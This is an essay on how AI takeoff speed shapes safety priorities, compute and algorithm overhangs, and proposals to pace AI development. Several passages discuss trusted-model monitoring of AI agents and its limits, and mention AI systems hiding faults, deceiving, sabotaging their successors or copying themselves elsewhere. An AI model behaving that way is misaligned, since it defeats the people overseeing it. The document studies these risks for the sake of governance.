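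If many companies, countries and public institutions have comparable AI systems, it is harder for one group to dominate the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that this could preserve checks on power, and that AI could make the world more stable where it helps defenders more than attackers. But with more developers, it is harder to get everyone to stop, and safety depends more on the least careful developers. Nobody can recall a powerful model once its developer has released it for anyone to download.

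The threshold model shows how much centralisation might have to lower a to make the world safer overall. Suppose that a is 30% and m is 10% with several developers, and that a single project would raise m to 30%. If both kinds of takeover were equally bad, the project would have to cut a to below 10%. If a human takeover were only half as bad, cutting a to about 21% would be enough. The numbers are invented and leave out terrorism and war, but they show why people who agree that centralisation would reduce racing can still disagree about whether it is a good idea.

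There are options between these extremes. Several developers could agree on common safety limits, which would reduce racing without putting one group in charge. A company could also let courts, legislatures and rival political parties use its best models without letting anyone download them. This would spread some of the benefits of powerful AI while making theft and misuse harder, but the company could still withdraw access or give its own executives better models. A single project could have several independent overseers, although they would need enough expertise and authority to stop its leaders.

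The best choice also depends on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, there may be time to negotiate common limits and build institutions that can restrain whoever has the best AI. In a fast one, governments may feel forced to either continue a race they can't slow or centralize development in a single project before they have learned how to supervise it.

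## What safety work does each scenario call for?

People working on AI safety have to choose projects before they know how fast a takeoff will be. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed generally pushing for a slow takeoff where people can influence its speed, because a slow one would leave time for much more safety work. They also proposed aiming early safety research at a fast takeoff, because few others would have time to help if one happened.

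People can prepare for a fast takeoff while trying to prevent one, just as a town can build a dam to make floods rarer and still buy boats that are useful only in a flood. But it would be a mistake to assume a fast takeoff will happen when making a decision that affects how likely it is.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to lead to more and better safety work. Researchers would know much more about the systems they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern about AI might match or exceed concern about climate change, and lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

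The two rules can favour different AI designs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, a serious drawback in a fast takeoff. But if it were also too opaque to improve itself quickly, it would make a fast takeoff less likely, and they thought this might be reason enough to prefer it. Their guess that opacity might slow self-improvement now looks doubtful, because today's language models are also hard to understand from the inside, yet they contribute a great deal to AI research.

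### How much one more unit of work is worth

Suppose people would do 100 units of safety work in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, where a unit might be a year of one researcher's time. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of the total brings the same benefit. Going from 100 units to 200 then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, and the value of one extra unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total. If a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, the expected values are:

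- aimed at a fast takeoff: 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001
- aimed at a slow takeoff: 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009

The extra unit is worth about eleven times more when aimed at the fast case, and the fast case remains the better target as long as its chance is above about 1%. So someone who doubts a fast takeoff will happen can still have good reason to prepare for one. According to Wiblin (2026), Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

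The same numbers are also a reason to try to slow the takeoff. Moving one percentage point of probability from a fast takeoff to a slow one would do as much good as adding nearly 60 units to the 100 in the fast case. The example doesn't show which would be easier.

Fast-takeoff research loses its advantage if it would be much less effective in that scenario. New AI systems might make its results obsolete within weeks, or companies might have no time to adopt them. If an extra unit of this research were only a twentieth as effective, its expected value would fall to 0.00005, which is less than that of an extra unit of slow-takeoff research.

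| Returns to safety work | Chance of a fast takeoff | Effectiveness in a fast takeoff, compared with a slow one | Value of a unit aimed at the fast case, compared with the slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50% | Equal | 100 times |
| Logarithmic | 10% | Equal | 11 times |
| Logarithmic | 1% | Equal | About the same |
| Logarithmic | 10% | One-twentieth | Just over half |
| Square root | 10% | Equal | 1.1 times |

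The last row matters because logarithmic returns are only a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt argues that they are common in fields with many unrelated problems, where people tend to solve the easiest ones first. In the United States, for example, the number of newly approved drugs has grown roughly linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially. But the rule tends to fail in new fields, where returns may be higher. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of all contributors in new fields and with the logarithm in mature ones. If AI safety still behaves like a new field, the fast case has almost no advantage in this example.

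### What companies will do anyway

Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that takeoff speed also affects which research is worth doing. In a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so the people who are already worried have to do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the faults of more powerful systems appear first in weaker ones, and companies work on them because they want products that behave well. In that case, worried researchers should try to predict which problems industry will neglect.

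Some alignment researchers had proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other systems' answers, or having two systems debate each other. Shlegeris came to think that companies would try simple versions of these ideas without encouragement, and that it was more useful to work out where those versions would stop working.

Companies have since done a lot of alignment research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by leading AI companies and American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while problems that arise after release, such as bias, got less attention. This fits Shlegeris's prediction, but it doesn't show that commercial motives were enough. Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift partly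 to concern about existential risk, and some of the companies employ many people who share that concern.

Shlegeris expected people to notice slightly misaligned products and to learn from small disasters. A critic replied that companies have a reason to fix only the faults that customers notice. A social network may change its algorithm if users complain about clickbait, but users may be happy with an algorithm that shows them only opinions they already hold. Training AI systems on human approval could create a similar problem by teaching them to hide their faults. The Hugging Face incident partly supports Shlegeris, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring afterwards, but the break-in was easy to recognise as harm once someone had found it. The critic's point suggests that independent researchers should concentrate on faults that make a product look better, such as flattery and successful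 deception.

A lot of late work also can't always replace an early start. If the necessary research takes six years and the takeoff lasts five, hiring thousands more people in the final year may not help, because some results depend on earlier ones and it can take years to persuade every important developer to use a new method.

Neglecting slow takeoff would be a mistake, because it is safer only if institutions notice problems and act on them, which takes preparation. The world may also change so much during a slow takeoff that plans built around today's companies and laws become useless. This possibility favours basic research and adaptable people over detailed plans for particular organisations.

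The 10,000 units of work in the worked example would also be divided very unevenly between problems. Companies might do nearly all of that work on faults that hurt sales, and almost none on the gradual loss of human influence. If a neglected problem received only 100 units even in a slow takeoff, an extra unit on it would be worth nine times as much as one on the fast case, assuming the problems were equally important. It's therefore better to estimate neglect for each problem than for a whole scenario.

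### Who should prepare for which scenario

The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, applies this to the choice of where to focus, comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These dates describe timelines rather than takeoff speeds, but Forethought expects later timelines to come with slower takeoffs, because if improvements are hard to find, AI will arrive later and then advance more slowly. A later takeoff is also more likely to depend on the slower loop through chip production.

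Two contributors estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover. One put it 29% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and the other 54% higher, mainly because extreme concentration of power looked more likely in a rushed takeoff. By these estimates, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 world. The contributors rated 2045 below 2035, largely because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They describe many of their inputs as guesses and say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so these numbers aren't enough to decide which scenario to work on.

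Forethought's practical advice depends on what people have to offer:

- **Experienced researchers and policymakers** who can start immediately should probably focus on early takeoffs, because there would be little time to train anyone else.
- **Funders** may do more good in a takeoff around 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, and a slower takeoff might let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers.
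- **People working on other dangers**, such as coups, should lean towards later takeoffs. Their work matters only if there is no AI takeover, and Forethought thinks the chance of avoiding one is higher if AI arrives later.

The advice about coups is the least convincing. In an earlier paper, Forethought itself argued that people could use AI to seize power before AI could do so alone, because it is easier for an AI system to take over with the help of people who already have some power. Anyone trying to prevent such coups would need to prepare for an early takeoff too.

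The time left also affects whether to do research now or recruit people who can do it later. A 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project suggested that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much if done then instead of later, since researchers might easily pick the wrong problem, while recruiting people or changing the field's direction could be worth ten times as much. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Now that some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, researchers are less likely to pick the wrong problem, and new recruits have less time to become useful. Slower projects can still be worthwhile, since a five-year project with a one-in-five chance of finishing too late keeps 80% of its expected value.

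### A fast takeoff with misaligned AI

In a fast takeoff, companies would have to rely mostly on safety methods they could use immediately. The most useful early research would give them better tests for deception, ways to monitor AI agents, and plans for what to do when a model fails a test. For example, a company could decide in advance which test results would make it cancel a training run, instead of arguing about them while a rival catches up.

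Many of these methods use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones. Forethought expects them to work less well if capability rises quickly, so researchers need to find out how large the capability gap between the models can get before the methods stop working. Researchers could also turn more safety problems into tasks with reliable tests, so that automated researchers could start on those tasks as soon as they were good enough.

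Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that AI capabilities won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow smoothly. If that is right, lessons from today's models should still apply to slightly better ones, even when progress is fast. But if AI suddenly replaced most human researchers, research effort could jump, and the assumption would be much less reassuring.

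### A fast takeoff in which people seize power

Several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Governments will need an equivalent check when AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes requiring several people to approve the use of autonomous weapons, and training government AI systems to obey the law instead of simply following instructions.

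Someone also has to check that governments follow such rules. AI companies are badly placed to do this because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Forethought therefore wants governments to log their use of AI and treat the logs as official records, and legislatures to have the technical skill to inspect them. These logs could make AI systems easier to audit than human officials, although secrecy would remain a problem in military and intelligence work.

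Another useful task is to design a national AI project that nobody could easily use for a coup. Besides independent overseers, it might have outside audits and an expiry date. A government would probably set up such a project during a crisis, when it would be more likely to use an existing plan than to write a careful new one. Forethought accepts that some safeguards could slow the adoption of AI, which would put a democracy at a disadvantage against a hostile rival.

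### A slow loss of control

If people could lose control gradually, researchers need ways to tell when AI is helping people and when it is replacing their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists this among the research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. The others are to find the tipping points after which people would struggle to recover their influence, and to measure which remedies work. The paper suggests that long-term studies might detect a decline before its worst effects, but says that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition.

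*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes one possible warning sign. Teams of people and AI might outcompete human-only teams but produce work that reflects human values less well. Researchers could look for this by giving both kinds of team the same assignments over several years. They could also develop benchmarks that measure how well AI works with people. Developers often train models to score well on benchmarks, so these might encourage them to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

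### Widespread misuse

Defenders need access to new abilities before attackers get them. Anthropic tried to arrange this through Project Glasswing, which helped important organisations strengthen their defences before the company deployed a model with much better hacking skills. The project is a useful precedent, but it let a private company decide who could prepare. Public rules for choosing the recipients would keep most of the benefit and give the company less power over everyone else.

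In biology, early access to AI has to go together with physical preparation and with safeguards that stop public models from helping people make pathogens. Physical defences work whether an attacker used a commercial model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

| Case | Most useful early work | Why it may be too late once takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff with misalignment | Tests for deception, monitoring, and agreed conditions for stopping | Each new model may arrive before researchers understand the last one |
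| Fast takeoff with power seizure | Limits on military AI, audits for secret loyalties, and plans for independent oversight | Those who are gaining power can block the rules |
| Slow erosion of control | Measures of human influence, and AI that works well with people | People may already depend on the systems they want to change |
| Widespread misuse | Early access for defenders, safeguards on public models, and stockpiles | Construction and manufacturing take months or years |

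### Work that helps in every case

Research on auditing AI systems is valuable in all four cases. Independent auditors are more likely to discover a misaligned agent or a hidden loyalty if AI systems keep reliable records of what they do, and if the auditors have the skill and access to check them. The same records could show that an organisation no longer makes its own decisions, or that a customer is trying to make a weapon. But a government could also use them to watch its opponents, so auditing research has to cover limits on who can see them.

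Governments also need officials who understand AI and can use it. In 2025, Forethought noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Secure systems and staff training would help a government whether it had to investigate a company or respond to an epidemic.

Better protection against model theft is useful in most scenarios. It makes it harder for criminals or foreign agents to steal a model and for a misaligned system to copy itself elsewhere. But it does very little to stop people from gradually handing their decisions to AI.

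### Work that has to come first

Preparation is most urgent when a problem will arrive before AI can help solve it, or when an opportunity to act will disappear. For example, AI researchers can currently pressure their employers by threatening to leave, but they will lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs. Leaders also have more reason to accept limits on power, including international agreements, before they know who will benefit from breaking them.

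Other work has to come early. Elections and appointments determine who will be in charge during a takeoff, and replacing those people can take years. Researchers who want to know whether AI has weakened human influence need measurements from before any weakening began, because a baseline is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

Some problems can wait until AI makes them easier to solve. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, for example, people gain little by expanding the manual search for new drugs now. In safety research, AI agents are already good at reducing known faults that have reliable tests, so human researchers can increasingly leave that work to them and focus on faults nobody knows how to test for.

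Waiting is risky if nobody has agreed when to stop. Forethought suggests choosing a clear trigger in advance, such as AI automating half of machine-learning researchers' work, because a series of modest advances may never feel like an emergency. That point could be close, since Claude's share of Anthropic's research would reach half in January 2027 if it kept growing at its mid-2026 rate.

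## Would slowing AI now make a later takeoff faster?

Someone who wants a slow takeoff might still oppose slowing AI development today, because that could create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or known methods that would allow a sudden jump once the restraint is lifted. If chips pile up during a pause, companies could build much larger systems as soon as it ends, skipping the small steps that make a slow takeoff safer.

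Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument well known. In a 2023 statement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Starting early would probably mean "less of a compute overhang" and make it easier for developers to coordinate.

The full argument starts from the claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer, partly because developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Building AI early makes such a takeoff more likely, because chips are still scarce and only a few companies can compete. Time during a takeoff is also more useful than time before it, since researchers can experiment on powerful systems directly and governments tend to regulate what they can already see. It can therefore make sense to reach AGI sooner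 if doing so makes the takeoff longer. If the takeoff would be equally slow either way, the same reasoning favours waiting.

### What would pile up during a halt?

Suppose usable compute doubles every year and governments stop all large training runs for three years. Without the halt, developers would have trained models with two, four and then eight times today's compute, and could have studied each one before building the next. After the halt, their first new run could use eight times as much compute as their last one. With the extra chips, they could also run eight times as many copies of an existing model.

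If only compute mattered, this halt would gain very little. The eightfold model would arrive in the third year either way, but after a halt researchers would not have studied the two intermediate models first.

Better algorithms matter too, though. If they become three times as efficient each year, roughly the long-run trend, then effective compute normally grows sixfold a year. The effect of a three-year halt then depends on what continues in the meantime:

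| What continues during the halt | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Ordinary progress packed into the jump | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms, at full speed | 216 times | 3 years | None |
| Algorithms only | 27 times | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Chips only | 8 times | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Both, but growing only 30% and 50% a year | About 7 times | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
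| Neither | None | None | 3 years |

In most of these cases, the halt provides more time and also causes a jump. A developer with spare compute could avoid the jump by doubling the size of its runs and testing the result before doubling again. But few developers would do this voluntarily while rivals were free to use every chip they had, so whether a jump occurs depends heavily on the rules in force when the halt ends.

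### Would companies keep buying chips?

AI developers cause much of the growth in the supply of chips, but the overhang argument assumes that the supply would grow whatever they do. In the trends that Genewein and colleagues combined, computing power per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware rises 2.5-fold. If both trends continued for three years, the amount of new computing power added each year would grow about 53-fold. If a halt froze investment at its present level, that amount would grow about 3.4-fold.

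The argument for using up the existing stock of chips is awkward for OpenAI, because its spending on compute has been tripling every year and buying chips at that rate adds to the stock. Impressive models also attract investors, so building AI early can make the supply of hardware grow faster.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that AI stocks were already falling before the American midterm elections because investors doubted that revenue would justify the spending. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. A ban on better models would probably make investors even more cautious.

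However, existing models might keep demand for computing power high. In September 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that AI agents use so much of it that the industry needs everything it is building. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) also describes a different kind of overhang, the abilities that models already have but customers don't yet use. Slower model development would shrink this overhang by giving people time to start using those abilities. So a halt could let chips pile up while making society better prepared for the next models.

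The argument's claim about coordination also depends on who gets the chips. A delay could let new rivals, including Chinese ones, enter the race. But Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves. The lead would be less reassuring if export controls failed during a slowdown.

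### An overhang of ideas

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that algorithmic ideas could accumulate even faster than chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. He reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

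That is a small amount of computing compared with what the hardware now planned could do. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to be capable of about 10^23 calculations a second by 2030. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 17 minutes. No real training run could use all of a company's chips so efficiently, but a developer could make its runs much larger by taking chips from other work. So some of the hardware overhang that people fear a pause would create exists even without a pause.

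Kaplan's evidence weakens the claim that scarce chips keep progress gradual, since capabilities have risen quickly without enormous training runs. So a halt that only limited the size of those runs would not affect the main source of recent progress. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress may keep accelerating without much larger runs as AI takes over more research on algorithms.

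The improvements that accumulate would include better data as well as better designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public data and methods from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the proportions may be different for leading models. But people could keep collecting and cleaning data during almost any halt.

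Chips and ideas can also make each other more valuable, because some algorithms, such as the transformer, help big training runs most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Several such methods, discovered during a halt, could all improve efficiency when large runs resumed. But researchers who couldn't do large runs would find it hard to recognise these methods, so fewer would accumulate.

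Research on algorithms is harder to stop than access to chips is to limit, because the research is harder to monitor. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that any compute that escapes the restrictions becomes more powerful as algorithms improve. This could limit how long a halt lasts. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking compute, and a commenter adds that secret projects look easier than before.

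Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, cautions that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also guesses that the latest methods cut the compute needed for a given model to about a third. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then take 10^26, which would still be hard to hide. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better algorithms. A stock of spare chips would therefore speed up research after a halt, even if individual training runs stayed small.

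### Would progress after a halt be faster than without one?

AI could progress quickly after a halt, but in every case in the table it at most catches up to where it would have been without one. A halt would bring dangerous AI sooner only if it somehow made people produce chips or ideas faster.

The more plausible worry is that AI would arrive later but then improve faster. In the standard model, once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software efficiency is c × C^λ × A^(λ−β), where C is compute and A is software efficiency. If λ is 1 and compute grows eightfold during the halt while software does not improve, software will then improve eight times as fast as it would have from the same starting point without the extra compute. The overhang argument is therefore right that a takeoff from a given level of software is faster with more chips.

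The comparison is different for the same date with and without the halt. Without the halt, developers would have had the same chips and better software. Suppose that software would have been 27 times as efficient. If r is 1.5, it would then be improving 24 times as fast as at the start, compared with eight times after the halt. If r is 0.8, it would be improving only 3.5 times as fast, because researchers would have used up the easier ideas. In this model, a halt makes progress faster on that date only if r is below 1, when software alone couldn't sustain an explosion anyway.

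Using chips as they arrive, without a pause, hasn't been enough to keep AI progress steady. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed set of its own code before the later stages of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. This happened even though the industry had never paused and let chips accumulate. An earlier pause might have led to an even sharper acceleration, so this doesn't refute the overhang argument.

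### Slowing early and slowing late

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on when the extra time comes. In the case where only chips pile up, society gains three years with today's AI but loses 1.2 years of gradual progress through more capable systems. The trade is bad if a year with those later systems is worth more than about two and a half years with today's. Early in AI's development, a year with later systems could easily have been worth that much, because people could learn so little from the models that existed.

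Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues against the pause that some people called for in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He says current models can, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

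People who disagree about early pauses can therefore agree on slowing down just before the dangerous range. A slowdown then would give people who worry about overhangs the extra time when it is most useful, and people who wanted to stop years ago would still prefer it to no slowdown at all. Laws are also easier to pass once the danger is visible.

But a late slowdown can also create an overhang, which could grow faster than one created by an early slowdown. If AI has made research ten times as fast, and companies keep doing research for six months without training new models, they would accumulate five years of ordinary progress. A late slowdown therefore has to cover research as well as training.

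Moving chips to other work doesn't remove the overhang either. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a plan in which a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and serves more customers instead. If the limit ended, the company could more than triple the compute for that research the next day.

Slowing AI development leaves room for a smaller jump later than halting it does. Suppose usable compute doubled every year, but developers could increase their training runs only 1.5-fold a year. After three years, the runs would be 3.4 times larger, and lifting the limit would allow a further 2.4-fold jump, compared with eightfold after a complete halt. Researchers would also have seen several models along the way. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports this kind of pacing for a similar reason, but considers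 a halt that ends with the world in a worse position a blunder.

The main difficulty with slowing AI late is recognising when to do it. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything right at some indefinite point in the future. Such a company may wait for final proof of a crisis, and that proof never comes. In a fast takeoff, the period when slowing down would help might last only a few months, which is too short to negotiate limits from scratch. Carlsmith therefore wants governments and companies to develop the ability to slow AI down early, even if they don't use it yet.

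By late 2026, the dispute is partly about whether this late stage has begun. Amodei thinks it is time to slow down but opposes a halt. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, an overhang is a better reason to control chips and research during the slowdown, and to end it gradually, than to keep going at full speed.

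### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI no longer argues for moving quickly to avoid an overhang. In September 2026, Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing its development, possibly alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he also said focusing more on safety would have a downside but would be worth it. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers wouldn't cross until they could monitor AI better.

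This is a clear change of emphasis, but Altman's underlying theory may be the same. In 2023, OpenAI already wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developers might need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might have to limit how fast they increased their training compute. Altman could believe both that a pause in 2023 would have caused a dangerous overhang and that a slowdown now would help. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also still distinguishes pacing innovation from stopping it.

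## How could a takeoff be slowed or steered?

To slow a takeoff, governments would have to notice that AI research was accelerating and have some way to limit it. They would also have to be ready for the effects if the limits failed. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, set these three priorities for policymakers. They want governments to prepare the measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

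### Seeing a takeoff coming

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so they could automate most of their research before anyone outside noticed. Chan and colleagues find that existing frameworks, such as the laws in California and New York, either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which figures companies must report.

They suggest requiring standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Some figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes and the pace at which algorithms improve, would help detect an explosion that had already begun. Others would help estimate whether one is possible, such as how companies divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of this split, which is one reason their estimates are so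 uncertain. Companies would also report any incidents involving their research systems and how they oversee those systems.

Ord suggests that companies report generation times, which would add information these figures could miss. Suppose AI's share of a company's research rises from 26% to 80%, but each round of improvement still takes six months. Progress may be faster, but runaway growth would require the rounds to get shorter. If they shrank from six months to six weeks, that would be a warning even if AI's share of the work hadn't changed. Companies would need a common definition of a round.

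Anthropic already publishes measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. But the company chose the definitions and produced the numbers itself. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require companies to admit independent auditors or supervisors. They cite the American nuclear regulator, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the agency that supervises national banks. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic under a voluntary version of this arrangement. Anthropic made redactions, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material.

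Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But a company that grants access voluntarily can later withdraw it. A legal requirement would prevent this, and it could also let a regulator read evidence that the company has good reason to keep from competitors.

### What should a speed limit measure?

Governments could make companies meet safety requirements before continuing development, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues propose both, without choosing specific numbers. Ord mentions monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels and bans on some kinds of recursive self-improvement. Enforcing a limit on capability requires a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate.

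The common limits that Pachocki proposed in November would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects better algorithms and data, which a limit on training compute would miss. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki accepts that publishing these figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

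Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on them. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Anthropic also warns that a loss limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

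Companies might also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but would find other cases harder to judge, such as a company that trained its models on something other than predicting the next fragment of text.

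Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that existing models need only more reinforcement learning to become superhuman AI researchers, in which case a loss limit would come too late. They still support the idea as a first standard that companies could improve over time, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

### Limiting what goes into AI research

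Another approach is to limit the resources that companies put into making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group calls tentative, starts with a pause in which the US government would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. This would be a stopgap until better rules were ready.

A more lasting version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave only 5% for improving capabilities, compared with 64% in Larsen and Dean's example of a company's present spending. A lot of research improves both safety and capabilities, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish most of the code and all of the results from their safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its products would be paying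 for work whose benefits it had to give to its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting with about 5% for safety and raising the share once the rules work.

Governments could restrict which models do AI research. Under one proposal, companies could use a model for this only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model would then have much less opportunity to sabotage its successor, and the public would probably have access to it before it started doing AI research. In Ord's terms, the rule would keep the generation time from falling below nine months, which would rule out a vertical asymptote, although progress could still be fast. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt an intelligence explosion will happen might also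 accept the rule, because they would expect it to have few drawbacks.

Lawmakers have begun to consider such limits. In December 2026, the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for advanced AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model in that research. The bill would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Lifland and colleagues think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, but they aren't neutral, since they advised one of its co-sponsors.

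Dario Amodei wants the law to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day limit of this kind to itself.

### Checking how companies use their computers

Almost any limit on AI research requires reliable accounts of how companies use their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that even a rule about the age of models requires them, because a company could break the rule on unmonitored computers.

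Larsen and Dean propose that companies record every use of their chips and let auditors check the records. They admit that the basic version wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing power, stricter limits would need more accurate audits. A company allowed to use 15% for capabilities could secretly use 21%, two-fifths over its limit, while one allowed 5% could use 11%, more than twice its limit.

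Even if the audits worked, the limits might not be enough. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would probably not prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the extra time to agree on something more lasting.

### Setting a limit on risk instead of speed

The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a regime that limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work would cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. A company could then move faster if it made its systems safer. If its models tried to sabotage their successors, the company would have a reason to withdraw them instead of just developing them more slowly.

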